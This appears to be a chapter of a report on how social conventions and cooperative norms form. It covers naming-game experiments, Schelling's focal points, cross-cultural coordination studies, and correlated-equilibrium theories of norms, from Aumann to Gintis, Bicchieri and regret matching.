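### Conventions that people formed in experiments

Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, tested whether a large group could form a convention without leaders or information about the group as a whole. They recruited people online to play a naming game. In each round, two players saw a picture of the same face and each typed a name for it. Each player gained 50 cents if the names matched and lost 25 cents if they didn't, though no balance could fall below zero. The players then saw what their partner had typed and moved on to another partner. They didn't know how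 many people were playing and earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed.

The result depended on which players could be paired. In some groups of 24, each player had only four possible partners, either neighbours on a ring-like network or people connected at random. Players on the ring-like networks coordinated quickly at first, in some cases matching half the time by the fourth round, but rival names became firmly established in different parts of the network. After 25 rounds, pairs in both kinds of network still failed to match at least a quarter of the time, and on average only a third of the players used the most popular name.

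In other groups, any two players could be paired. These players matched less often at first because they rarely met the same person twice, but then one name took over. More than 60% of players used it by round 12, and all of them did by round 22. The same happened in groups of 48 and in one group of 96. In every trial, players suggested more names than there were people in the group.

Local contact let a less risky option spread in the ring of hunters, but it had the opposite effect here. No name was better or safer than another, so nothing helped one cluster's name spread to the next. If real societies resemble these networks, people facing identical choices may follow different conventions even within a single population.

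Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) later measured how firmly such a convention holds in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They placed 194 people in ten groups of 20 to 30 to play a similar game, earning 10 cents for each match. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates of the researchers began typing a different one and never switched. The other players could not tell who the confederates were.

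In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the players (21% at most), an average of only 6% of the other players had adopted the new name by the end. In the five groups with 25% or more, a majority of the other players adopted it. Where confederates made up 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% of the others did. One pair of groups differed by a single confederate, and the new name succeeded only in the group with the extra one.

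The threshold isn't a constant of human nature, as Centola and colleagues warn. It is consistent with a model in which people choose the name they have seen most often in their last 12 or so encounters. In simulations reported with the paper (Centola and colleagues, *Supplementary Materials*, 2018), people who remembered 100 encounters held out until the minority reached 40%. If people valued matching on the new name twice as much as matching on the old one, less than 10% would be enough. Even so, the experiment shows that a modest-sized group can overturn a convention that withstands individual dissenters. Accidents of history can therefore also matter by affecting whether such a group exists.

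Some evidence counts against the view that history decides. Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola, in *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, found that separate large populations converged on similar categories for novel and ambiguous things, although earlier theories had predicted that they would diverge. Names for a face may be unusually arbitrary, whereas people may find some ways of sorting things slightly more natural than others, and large groups may be more likely to settle on those.

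The philosopher Cailin O'Connor argues that arbitrariness comes in degrees for this sort of reason, and that we should measure it by how likely each possible outcome is to emerge. The two flag codes are equally likely, so the choice between them is as arbitrary as a coin toss. The stag hunt is less arbitrary because the group would end up hunting hare two times out of three if every initial share of stag hunters were equally likely. For cooperative norms, asking how likely each outcome is seems better than asking whether history decides them.

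### Where cooperation differs from coordination

A player in the naming game who knows that everyone else types "Mary" has no reason to type anything else, so the convention doesn't need punishments to sustain it. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma does, because a player who knows that the other will cooperate still does better by defecting. Lewis thought that conventions tend to acquire some enforcement even though they don't need it, because people expect and want one another to conform and reproach those who don't. Margaret Gilbert replied that a group could follow a Lewis convention without ever treating it as a norm.

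Many cooperative norms don't meet Lewis's definition. In Sugden's example, two people want the same thing, and a fight would hurt each of them more than giving way. They can avoid fighting if whoever already has the thing defends it and the other backs off, which is roughly how the lobster plots at Punta Allen work. But this rule fails Lewis's fourth condition, because the person who backs off would prefer the owner to break the rule and share. Cooperation backed by punishment also fails it, since an offender would rather not be punished. Sugden and Peter Vanderschraaf therefore drop the fourth condition. A convention is then a pattern that each person has reason to follow if the others do, and that could have been different. Most of the equilibria in the folk theorems fit this description.

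People often care a great deal about which cooperative norm they live under, whereas nobody in the naming game cared which name won. Under the lopsided rule, for instance, Column would much rather swap roles with Row. Precedent can still hold such a rule in place, but we can't infer from the naming experiments how large a discontented minority would have to be to change a rule that benefits the people they need to persuade.

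The analogy with the stag hunt is closer, because repetition turns the choice between grim trigger and constant defection into a game of the same kind. At δ = 0.9, grim trigger is the better choice if more than about 6% of the others use it, so it is easily the less risky strategy. That share rises as players become less patient, reaching half at δ = 0.6. Below δ = 0.6, constant defection is risk-dominant, even though grim trigger can sustain cooperation down to δ = 0.5. Rare mistakes would therefore favour cooperation among patient players and defection among those only just patient enough to cooperate.

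This kind of selection can't favor either of the two villages' opposite customs, which are mirror images like the flag codes. If the villagers have no other reason to prefer one custom, each village will probably keep the one it happened to start with.

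## Focal points: whether what stands out is universal or cultural

A group might settle on one of two equally good customs because of its history, or because one is more obvious. Thomas Schelling gave the example of a husband and wife who lose each other in a department store without having agreed where to meet. Each wants to go where the other will go, which depends on where the other expects them to go. They will probably find each other if one place in the store strikes them both as obvious. Schelling called a choice of this kind a *focal point*. If the same things were obvious to everyone, separate groups could arrive at the same conventions without contact. But if people learn what is obvious from their own society, focal points would help keep the conventions of different groups different.

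### Schelling's matching problems

Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), put a series of problems to an informal sample of people. They couldn't communicate, and they won only if their answers matched:

- **Name heads or tails.** 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails.
- **Circle one of the numbers 7, 100, 13, 261, 99 and 555.** 37 out of 41 chose one of the first three, with 7 slightly ahead of 100.
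- **Mark one square in a four-by-four grid.** 24 out of 41 chose the upper left corner, and all but 3 of the others chose a square on the same diagonal.
- **Meet someone in New York, with no agreed place or time.** An absolute majority went to Grand Central Station, and virtually everyone went at noon.
- **Divide $100 into two piles in the same way as your partner.** 36 out of 41 made the piles equal.

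Two people drawn at random from those who answered the coin problem would have matched about 75% of the time, compared with 50% if they had tossed coins. The payoffs can't explain this, because matching on heads is worth the same as matching on tails. Game theorists usually assumed that the names of the options shouldn't affect how anyone plays. Schelling replied that players should use the names because they do better that way, and following a theory of rational play shouldn't make people do worse than they would without it.

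A conspicuous option doesn't help people coordinate if several others are equally conspicuous. Schelling gave some people a map with one house and many crossroads, and asked where they would go to meet a partner who had the same map. The eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads all chose different ones. On a map with many houses and one crossroads, people tended to choose the crossroads.

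Schelling also tried problems in which the players' interests conflicted. In one, two people each claimed a share of $100 and got nothing if their claims came to more than that. Of the 40 people asked, 36 claimed $50. In another version of the coin problem, player A got $3 and player B $2 if both chose heads, and the prizes were reversed if both chose tails. Heads was still more popular, chosen by 16 of 22 As and 15 of 22 Bs. Most Bs gave up the chance of the larger prize because they expected A to choose heads. But a random A and B would have matched only about 58% of the time, so conflict seems to have weakened the focal point considerably, even in Schelling's small sample.

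### How two people find the same clue

If Ann chooses heads because she expects Bob to, and Bob chooses heads because he expects Ann to, their expectations support each other. The same would be true if both expected tails, so some other kind of thinking must first lead them to expect one rather than the other.

Ann might begin with what people would choose if they had no reason to match anyone. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, call this *primary salience*. If more people would say "heads" than "tails" in that case, Ann can improve her chances of matching by saying "heads" too, even if she prefers tails. Choosing what you expect others to pick when they aren't trying to match is *secondary salience*.

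Mehta and colleagues asked some people simply to pick an answer and asked others to try to match a partner. According to the summary in Abitbol's *An Experiment on Intercultural Tacit Coordination* (2009), those who just picked matched more often than chance would predict, and those who tried to match did so more often still. So people share some habits of attention, but they also reason about how to use them.

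Secondary salience doesn't easily explain what happens when people have to name the same positive number. Schelling found that people who are just picking a number tend to choose ones such as 3, 7, 13, 100 and 1. When people were trying to match, two-fifths chose 1, both in Schelling's sample and in that of Mehta and colleagues. Provided everyone follows it, a rule such as "choose the smallest" works better than "choose a popular number", because there are many possible favourites but only one smallest positive number.

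*Team reasoning*, which the economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed, explains choices of this kind. Ann asks what she and Bob should do as a pair, rather than what she should do given what Bob will do. She finds the rule that would work best if both followed it, and does her part. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma at δ = 0.9, it is an equilibrium for both players to use grim trigger and also for both to always defect. A team reasoner would choose grim trigger because it is better for the pair. Taken far enough, though, team reasoning would have people cooperate even in a single prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium.

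### When the description changes the answer

Bacharach's theory of *variable frames* starts from the fact that people can only choose among options they can describe. A *frame* is the set of features a player notices. Suppose Ann and Bob win a prize if they choose the same one of ten buoys, three of which are red and seven blue. If neither notices the colours, they can only choose at random, and they match one time in ten. If both notice them, their best rule is to choose a red one, and they match one time in three.

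Now suppose that one blue buoy has a small crack. If both players are sure to notice it, they can always match by choosing that buoy. But each might miss it. Let *v* be the chance that a player notices the crack, independently of the other, and suppose both follow the rule "choose the cracked buoy if you see the crack, otherwise choose a red one". They always match if both see it, match one time in three if neither does, and never match if only one does. Their chance of matching is therefore *v*² + (1 − *v*)²/3.

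When *v* is 0.4, this comes to 28%, so they would do better to ignore the crack and choose a red buoy. When *v* is 0.8, it comes to about 65%, and the crack is the better clue. The two rules do equally well at *v* = 1/2. So two societies could face the same ten buoys and reason equally well, but give different answers because people in one are more used to looking for cracks.

One of Schelling's problems showed a similar effect in real answers. Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to pay a total of $25 in tax. Each wrote down a share, and if the shares came to less than $25, each had to pay the full $25. In effect, they were dividing a possible saving of $25, much as people in the earlier problem divided $100. But 7 of the 10 people with the lower income and 5 of the 6 with the higher income split the tax 10–15, in proportion to their incomes. When Schelling added details such as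 family size and spending habits, most people split it equally. The extra details didn't change the payoffs, but the incomes no longer stood out.

### Why a dollar's difference can matter

Even a small conflict of interest can disrupt coordination on a focal point. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) asked people to imagine that they and a partner were choosing between the Sears Tower in Chicago and the much less famous AT&T Building across the street. When both would get $100 for matching at either building, 90% of 60 people chose the Sears Tower, so a random pair would match 82% of the time. In another version, one player would get $101 and the other $100 for matching, and the building they matched at determined who got the extra dollar. Only 60% of 99 people then chose the Sears Tower, so a random pair would match about 52% of the time,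 barely more than the 50% expected from coin tosses.

This counts against the view that people generally reason as a team, since a sensible team wouldn't risk $200 over one dollar. Crawford and colleagues suggest that people instead use *level-k* reasoning, thinking only a few steps ahead. Suppose Player 1's prize is larger at the AT&T Building and Player 2's is larger at the Sears Tower. If each expects the other to pursue the larger prize, Player 1 goes to the Sears Tower and Player 2 goes to the AT&T Building, so they miss each other even though both were trying to accommodate the other.

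The skyscraper prizes were imaginary, but Crawford and colleagues' web appendix describes games with real prizes of $5 or $6. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) later varied the size of the prizes. When both players got the same prize, higher stakes made them coordinate on the salient label more often. When the prizes were unequal, higher stakes made no difference, and the matching rate stayed close to what the level-k model predicts. People may therefore reason as a team only when their interests coincide.

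Labels can still influence unequal bargains. The American Economic Association describes work by Isoni and colleagues in which the layout of disks on a screen made bargainers more likely to take the disks on their own side. A similar effect might help explain why people so readily accept that a plot of land belongs to whoever is closest to it or already there.

Most choices between cooperative norms resemble the unequal version of the skyscraper game. Under turn-taking at δ = 0.9, the first player to exploit the other averages about 11% more, a much larger difference than one dollar in a hundred. But unlike the skyscraper players, who had only one chance, people in a repeated game can recover from a few early mismatches, and once they have matched, they have a precedent to follow.

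### Whether people in different societies notice the same things

Abitbol put versions of Schelling's problems to 199 people from 45 countries, whom he recruited through the website of TED, an organisation that runs talks. The percentages choosing the same answers as Schelling's sample were as follows:

| Answer | Schelling's sample | International sample |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 86% | 69% |
| Upper left square | 59% | 18% |
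| The number 1 | 40% | 8% |
| Noon | Virtually all | 30% |
| $1 million, when naming any amount of money | 29% | 26% |
| Two equal piles of $100 | 88% | 83% |

Equal division held up well, but the upper left square and the number 1 did not. The most common number in the international sample was 7, chosen by 16%, even though Schelling's argument for 1 seems to apply anywhere. We would expect this result if people were guessing which number others would pick without much thought, instead of looking for a unique one. A clue that seems purely logical may therefore depend on people having learned to look for it.

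Abitbol doubts that culture caused these differences, because he found no significant differences between cultural groups within the sample. (The p-value for the meeting time was actually just under the usual 5% threshold, but one such result in nine tests is unsurprising.) But his tests can't explain the large gap between his sample and Schelling's. The international players answered online without pay, nobody could clarify the questions, and all of them spoke English and followed the same website. They may have been less careful than Schelling's respondents and more alike than their nationalities suggest.

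*Collectivism-individualism* (Mizrahi, Laufer and Zuckerman, 2020) compared 93 students in Israel with 95 in China on a visual task. Each player assigned circles on a board to squares and scored a point if a partner from the same university made all the same assignments. Players could assign each circle to the nearest square, keep clusters of circles together, or assign equal numbers of circles to each side of the board. The average chance of matching was 52% in both groups.

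The groups used these rules in different proportions. About 47% of the Chinese students tended to match well and favour closeness, compared with 28% of the Israelis. Those who matched well and favoured equality made up about 36% of each group. On a fully symmetric board where none of the rules gave an answer, Israelis matched 74% of the time and Chinese students 49%. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that Israelis tend to treat items on the right as focal. The two groups therefore seem to share a few rules but rank them differently, and local habits may matter most when those rules don't give an answer. Nobody played with a partner from the other country, so the experiment can't show how often a mixed pair would match.

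The evidence of cultural differences is clearer when the options have unequal payoffs. In *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games*, Jackson and Xing (2014) had more than 1,000 people, mostly from India and the United States, play a game with three equilibria. Two gave one player much more than the other, while the third gave both the same but had a slightly lower total. Participants living in India chose the unequal equilibria significantly more often than those living in the United States, who more often chose the equal one. According to a summary from the Santa Fe Institute, players in the two countries also expected different things of each other and were poor at predicting how people from the other culture would play.

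This weakens the case for equality as a universal focal point, though the experiment doesn't show what stood out to the players. Some may have noticed the equal option and rejected it because they wanted the larger total or were willing to gamble on the larger share. Either way, an Indian and an American who each followed the usual practice at home would often fail to match.

Nationality is also a crude measure of culture. *Can the Culture of Honor Lead to Inefficient Conventions?* (Brooks, Hoff and Pandey, 2016) describes a repeated coordination game among high- and low-caste men in India, in which one equilibrium was best for both players. Low-caste pairs overwhelmingly reached it, but only 47% of high-caste pairs did. According to Brookings' *Learning to cooperate and a culture of honor*, the 122 men came from ten villages in Uttar Pradesh, and the difference may depend on whether a player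 regards a loss caused by his partner as an insult. Players who mistake an early error for an attack may struggle to reach even an outcome that is plainly best for everyone.

### Clues that need no shared history

Grand Central Station is an obvious meeting place only for people with a particular background. In an interview with Region Focus (2005), Schelling explained that many of his respondents were students at Yale in the 1950s, when most students in New England attended single-sex colleges. Couples often met in New York, under the clock at the station's information desk. Names and holidays also stand out only to people who know them, and people probably choose "heads" over "tails" because English speakers usually say "heads" first.

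Other clues depend less on shared experience. Anyone who looks at a map with one house on it can see that the house is unique. Schelling mentions an extreme case, a 1959 proposal by the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison for finding radio signals from other civilisations. Neither side could suggest a frequency in advance, but hydrogen atoms everywhere in the universe emit radio waves at a distinctive frequency, 1,420 megacycles per second. Any astronomers listening would probably know about it and might expect others to choose it. This is close to a natural abstraction, because physics makes the frequency stand out, although both sides still need radio astronomy and the idea of looking for a unique frequency.

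Equality also seems a good candidate for a universal clue, but people first have to decide what to make equal. Fishers could equalize days at the best site, catch or income after costs, and they could do so by person, boat or family. In Schelling's tax problem, a $10–$15 split takes the same percentage of each person's income, while a $12.50–$12.50 split takes the same number of dollars. Two groups that both consider an equal division obvious might still accuse each other of cheating because they are equalizing different things.

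Players can sometimes use symmetry to choose a rule without relying on a shared culture. Suppose nothing distinguishes the two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so any rule they both find by reasoning has to treat them alike. This excludes turn-taking, which has to specify who goes first, and any rule that favors one player. Steady cooperation and constant defection both treat the players alike, and steady cooperation is better for both. This is probably the best case for strangers converging on a cooperative norm by reasoning alone.

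In the fishing game with sites worth 8 and 6, however, two fishers have to go to different sites on the first day to avoid crowding each other. If nothing distinguishes them, a fixed rule that treats them alike will send both to the same site. They need a difference that both notice, such as age or who arrived first, or they can leave it to chance. Age alone doesn't determine who goes where, because the older fisher could either get the better site or give it up.

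Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2017) develop a general theory of focal points. They define a focal point as a combination of strategies that respects the symmetries players see in a game and that the players choose according to a "meta-norm", a general principle that isn't specific to that game. But groups can have different meta-norms. Jackson and Xing's results could arise, for example, if more Americans put equality first and more Indians put the total payoff first.

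### What focal points explain about norms

In a repeated game, where many rules are stable, an obvious one can serve as a focal point and give everybody the same starting expectation. But focal points can't make a norm self-sustaining, so they don't remove the temptation to defect in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

Schelling thought this also helped explain why old rules persist. People may keep following a rule of etiquette after it has lost its original purpose, because everyone expects everyone else to follow it and breaking it would make them conspicuous. Laws can also provide focal points. *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* reports two experiments in which people tended to coordinate around what a legal rule prescribed. An official announcement can therefore change what people do by changing what they expect of one another, in addition to any effect of penalties.

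The main objection to such explanations is that they are too easy to invent afterwards. We could have said that equality was obvious if Schelling's respondents had split the tax equally, or appealed to fairness if they had taxed the richer person at a higher rate. Schelling accepted that nobody can predict by reasoning alone how well people will coordinate.

What stands out can be ambiguous even in very simple cases. Wolff (2017) discusses a row of four boxes labelled A, B, A and A. The B stands out because it is the only B, and the first and last boxes stand out because they are at the ends. The third box seems the least conspicuous, but it is also the only A in the middle, and Wolff's evidence suggests that it stands out more than the A at the end.

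Researchers can avoid explaining salience after the fact by measuring it separately. Wolff had people choose one of the four boxes in a questionnaire that didn't mention any game, and used other tasks to find out what people expected others to choose. Researchers can then test whether these answers predict behaviour in the game. Mehta and colleagues could do this by comparing what people picked when they had no reason to match with what they picked when they were trying to. To test whether focal points lead different societies to the same norms, researchers would have to measure what stands out in each society before looking at its norms.

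## Social norms as shared signals that coordinate play

Two fishers who want the same site can use an outside event to decide who gets it, such as who arrived first or how a coin landed. Several theorists think most social norms work roughly this way. On their view, a norm is a shared rule for responding to signals, and people follow it because they expect others to respond to the same signals in a matching way.

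### How a signal can improve on chance

Suppose two fishers reach the same patch of water, and each can either insist on having it or yield. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, uses these payoffs for a game of this kind, which game theorists call "chicken":

| | Column yields | Column insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row insists** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

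In two of the game's Nash equilibria, one fisher insists and the other yields. In the third, each yields with probability 2/3, which makes yielding and insisting equally good for the other fisher. Each averages 14/3, or about 4.67, and they fight in one encounter out of nine. If they toss a coin to decide who insists, they never fight, but they average only 4.5 because they also never share the patch.

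A neighbour with three cards can help them do better. The cards read "both yield", "Row insists, Column yields" and "Column insists, Row yields". The neighbour draws one at random and privately tells each fisher only his own part. Row then reasons as follows:

- **If he hears "insist"**, he knows that Column has heard "yield". Insisting earns 7 and yielding would earn 6.
- **If he hears "yield"**, Column is equally likely to have heard "yield" or "insist". Yielding earns an average of 4, and insisting would earn 3.5.

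Row therefore does best to obey if Column obeys, and vice versa. Each averages a payoff of 5, more than in the mixed equilibrium.

This works only because each fisher doesn't know what the other has heard. If both could see a card reading "both yield", each would insist to get 7. The neighbour could draw that card more than one time in three, but no more than half the time. At half, each fisher would average 5.25. Above half, a fisher who heard "yield" would insist, being too confident that the other had heard it too.

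Aumann introduced this idea in 1974 and called it a *correlated equilibrium*. Let p(j, k) be the probability that Row's signal suggests move j while Column's suggests k, and let h(j, k) be Row's payoff from those moves. Row has no reason to disobey if, for every suggested move j and every alternative q,

Σₖ p(j, k) × [h(j, k) − h(q, k)] ≥ 0.

The same must hold for Column. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which neither player's signal carries any information about the other's.

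Signals can't produce cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma. A coin could decide who exploits whom, which would give each player an average of 2.5 instead of the 1 from mutual defection. But the loser of the toss would get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so he would defect anyway. In the repeated game, the threat of permanent defection can sustain turn-taking even without a signal, and a coin could settle who goes first.

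Aumann also argued that a correlated equilibrium can arise without a neighbour with cards. Suppose it is common knowledge that all players choose the best action given their beliefs, and that their beliefs differ only because they have different information (the *common prior assumption*). An outside observer with the same prior would then expect the players' moves to form a correlated equilibrium, because each player's private information guides their choice as a card would.

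Without a common prior, the theory rules out very little. Aumann gives an example of a game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, yet both can expect to win 3 points on average because they disagree about the odds. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls the common prior assumption controversial. It's especially hard to justify for strangers from different societies.

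### Norms as choreography

The economist Herbert Gintis built a theory of norms on this result. In *Social norms as choreography* (Gintis, 2010), he compares a norm to a choreographer who coordinates everyone's moves. Traffic lights, a calendar or a custom about who goes first can play this role. Gintis assumes that the common prior comes from a society's culture, and he accepts that the theory fails where people disagree fundamentally about how their social life works.

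Traffic lights show why private signals matter. Lahno (2016), in *Norms as Equilibria*, considers a crossing where a driver gets 1 for stopping, 2 for going while the other stops, and 0 in a crash. Most lights have a short phase in which both directions are red. If both drivers knew they were in this phase, each would want to go. But if each direction is green 45% of the time and both are red for the remaining 10%, then when a driver sees a red light, there is only an 18% chance that the other light is also red. Going would earn an average of 0.36, less than the 1 for stopping.

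Gintis's main example of a norm is possession, under which the holder keeps the thing and the newcomer backs off. Suppose a territory is worth 6 and an injury costs 10. Two people who fight are equally likely to win or be hurt, so each averages −2, while two who both back down average 3 each. If they can't base their choice on who was there first, the only symmetric equilibrium is for each to fight with probability 0.6, which gives each an average of 1.2.

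If players follow the possession rule and each is the holder half the time, they never fight and their average payoff is 3. Among people who follow the rule, someone who always fought would average 2 and someone who always backed down would average 1.5, so everyone has reason to follow it.

Possession doesn't always improve payoffs. In the game of chicken it gives each fisher 4.5, slightly less than the 4.67 from the mixed equilibrium, because it prevents sharing as well as fighting. The fishers would still have reason to follow it once it was established.

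The opposite rule, "the newcomer takes it", would work equally well in either game. When followers of the two rules meet, both fight if the one who follows the possession rule is the holder, and both back down if he is the newcomer. With Gintis's payoffs they average 0.5 each, compared with 3 when both follow the same rule. In practice, whoever takes the territory under the opposite rule becomes the holder and has to give it up to the next arrival. The model omits this drawback, which may be one reason why the possession rule is so common.

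### Rules in equilibrium

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether institutions such as property are rules or patterns of behaviour. In *A Unified Social Ontology*, Guala and Hindriks (2014) use correlated equilibrium to argue that they are both. Each player in such an equilibrium follows a rule of the form "if X, then do Y". For possession, the rule is "if you were here first, insist; otherwise, yield". An observer would see a stable pattern of behaviour where the people involved would see a rule. In *Institutions, rules, and equilibria*, Hindriks and Guala (2015) call institutions *rules in equilibrium*, which excludes rules that exist only on paper and regularities that nobody treats as rules.

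The philosopher John Searle held that institutions depend on another kind of rule that has the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, arriving first might count as owning the site. Hindriks and Guala reply that such rules only introduce a convenient term. "Arriving first makes you the owner, and owners may fish here" has the same practical effect as "if you arrived first, you may fish here".

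The word "owner" still saves effort. Suppose people can acquire a site in three ways, and each way gives them the same four rights. Without the word, they would need twelve rules, one for each combination. With it, they need only seven, three for how someone becomes an owner and four for the rights an owner has. Two societies could therefore use different legal concepts and still behave in the same way, or use the same word for different arrangements.

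In his commentary on *Institutions, rules and equilibria* (2015), Ken Binmore argues that the theory doesn't need correlated equilibrium and that Nash equilibrium remains the right concept. Gintis himself notes that a correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a larger game that includes the signal, so the disagreement is partly about whether to count the signal as part of the game. But a model of the fishers still needs to include who arrived first, because that determines what they do.

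### Norms that change what people want

Signals help people choose among actions that are already worth taking. Cristina Bicchieri argues that social norms often also turn a game with a temptation to cheat into a coordination game. *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning* draws a similar distinction between norms that change payoffs and norms that select among equilibria.

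Lahno illustrates Bicchieri's model with the prisoner's dilemma used throughout this report. Once people believe that a norm of cooperation applies, they dislike outcomes in which one player breaks it. The model subtracts from each player's payoff the largest loss that the breach caused anyone, multiplied by a number k that measures how much the player cares about the norm. A lone defector costs the victim 3 points compared with mutual cooperation. With k = 1, the defector's 5 therefore becomes 2, and the victim's 0 becomes −3:

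| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 2, −3 | 1, 1 |

Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium even if the players meet only once, as it would be for any k of at least 2/3. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Because the victim of a breach now suffers more, a player should cooperate only if the other is at least 80% likely to cooperate. People who care about the norm may still break it if they doubt that others will follow it.

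In Bicchieri's view, people follow a norm only if they have the right expectations about others and recognise the situation as one where the norm applies. A cue can help them recognise it. Two societies might therefore both value fairness but behave differently because they see different situations as calling for it.

### How meaningless events can become signals

Morsky and Akçay ask how people could come to follow signals that nobody designed in *Evolution of social norms and correlated equilibria* (2019). In their model, a norm both prescribes what a person should do after some event and describes what that person expects others to do. The event needn't have any meaning of its own. In *How superstitions spread* (2019), a news release about the research, Akçay imagines a cyclist who sees a black cat at a crossing and takes it to mean that he should stop, or that another cyclist will. The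 cyclist benefits from acting on this belief if other people's superstitions happen to fit his.

People in the model follow a norm only if doing what it prescribes makes sense given what the norm leads them to expect. They also copy the beliefs of those who do well.

Possession provides a small example. In the game of chicken, a person could have any of four rules for his own conduct: always insist, always yield, insist only as the holder, or insist only as the newcomer. He could expect any of the same four from others, so there are sixteen possible norms. Only four of them make sense by their own lights, because it's always best to do the opposite of what the other person will do:

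| What a person expects of others | What he should then do | Result if everyone believes this |
|---|---|---|
| Holders insist, newcomers yield | The same | Everyone's expectations come true |
| Newcomers insist, holders yield | The same | Everyone's expectations come true |
| Others always yield | Always insist | Everyone fights |
| Others always insist | Always yield | Everyone shares, until someone notices that insisting pays |

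Morsky and Akçay prove that a norm can be evolutionarily stable only if it is *consistent*, which rules out the last two rows. This limits which kinds of belief can last but doesn't favour either of the first two rows over the other.

Puelma Touzel (2026), in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, reformulates the model in terms used for machine learning and works out when people will follow a signal. The signals have to be correlated enough to coordinate people, but uncertain enough to keep them from exploiting one another. In chicken, if insisting against someone who yields earns x points more than sharing, and the players never both receive "insist", then both can receive "yield" in at most 1/(1 + x) of encounters. The signals can therefore support less sharing when the temptation to insist is greater. With the payoffs above, x is 1 and the limit is half. If a lone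 insister got 9 instead of 7, x would be 3 and the limit would fall to a quarter.

The signals can sometimes be wrong. If each of the neighbour's two unequal cards comes up a third of the time, the fishers would still do best to obey even if the neighbour mistakenly told both of them to insist in up to a sixth of encounters.

How often signals occur together can also limit how people interpret them. Suppose the neighbour used red for "yield" and green for "insist", but a village learned the reverse. Under the original three cards, a villager who saw red would insist, but half the time the other villager would also have seen red and insisted. Insisting would earn 3.5 on average and yielding 4, so villagers would have a reason to abandon the reversed code. Two villages using these cards could therefore converge on the same reading without contact.

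This advantage disappears as both players see red together less often. With these payoffs, the reversed code is also an equilibrium if both see red in at most a fifth of encounters. Puelma Touzel's simulations similarly show populations adopting the signal-following norm from the vast majority of starting mixtures when both players often receive "stop", but many adopting the opposite norm when this is less common. Possession never signals both people to yield, so it works equally well whether the norm is for the possessor or the other person to yield.

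### Why learning from regret leads to a set of outcomes

Players can also reach correlated equilibrium by learning from their own past play. In 2000, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell described a simple method called *regret matching*. After each round, a player calculates how much more he would have earned, averaged over the whole game so far, if he had made some other move every time he made the one he just played. If this regret is positive, he switches to the other move with a probability proportional to it. Otherwise he repeats his last move.

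Suppose Row and Column have played chicken 300 times. Both yielded in 240 rounds, and each insisted alone in 30. Row earned 1,500 points in the 270 rounds when he yielded, but would have earned 1,680 by insisting in all of them. The difference averages 0.6 points over the 300 rounds, so Row becomes more likely to insist. If they had instead played each of the neighbour's three combinations 100 times, Row would have had no regrets. He would have earned 800 points in the rounds when he yielded, compared with 700 if he had insisted, and 700 points in the rounds when he insisted, compared with 600 if he had yielded.

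This calculation is the same as Aumann's condition, except that it uses the frequencies of past moves instead of the probabilities of signals. So if everyone's regrets shrink to zero, the frequencies must approach the set of correlated equilibria. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that the regrets do shrink to zero when every player uses their method.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra had reached a similar result in 1997 with players who forecast one another's moves. Their forecasts are *calibrated*, which means, for example, that when a player forecasts a 70% chance that the partner will yield, the partner yields about 70% of the time. If each player chooses the best reply to such forecasts, the forecasts serve as the signals and play again approaches the set of correlated equilibria.

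Neither method determines which point in the set the players approach. If Row always insists and Column always yields, Column has no regrets, because insisting would have earned 0 instead of 2. The reverse arrangement also leaves no regrets, and neither does taking turns. A few early random moves could lead two pairs of identical learners to opposite arrangements. Even a single pair might not settle, since the theorem guarantees only that the frequencies get close to the set.

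These learners also assume that their partner's moves would have been the same whatever they did. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates always sees that defecting would have earned 1 or 2 points more in that round. So if both players use regret matching on single moves, they end up defecting, even if they meet many times. To learn how cooperation is enforced, they would have to consider how a breach changes what the other player does later.

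### What the theory leaves unexplained

Correlated equilibrium makes equilibrium selection harder in one respect. Chicken has three Nash equilibria but infinitely many correlated ones, because the neighbour can vary how often each card comes up. Gintis regards this variety as a strength, since real social life is richer than the simple games underneath it. His view is reasonable for describing norms, but predicting them requires knowing which signals a group uses.

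The theory doesn't explain where those signals come from. Lahno points out that it takes shared expectations as given, so explaining why people have them requires psychology or sociology. Morsky and Akçay provide part of the explanation by showing how people could come to share expectations they didn't start with. Puelma Touzel adds that people could use others' recent behaviour as the signal instead of an outside event. Such a norm would sustain itself, but its content would still depend on how people happened to behave at first.

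Possession may be less arbitrary than most signals. Gintis notes that the same analysis applies to territorial animals, which suggests that using this cue doesn't require a shared culture. But people still have to agree on what counts as possession. A fisherman at Punta Allen kept his plot from day to day, while fishing a site one day gave a fisherman at Alanya no claim to it the next. A visitor who generally respected possession still wouldn't know which rule applied.

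Lahno's deeper objection is that the theory doesn't explain why norms feel binding. It can explain why stopping at a red light is prudent if others will drive through on green, but not why a driver thinks he ought to stop. Even the expectations in Bicchieri's account that Lahno calls "normative" are beliefs about what other people think, and a person can hold them without feeling any obligation. Lahno also observes that people keep following norms after they notice chances to gain by breaking them, which is hard to explain if they comply only when complying benefits them.

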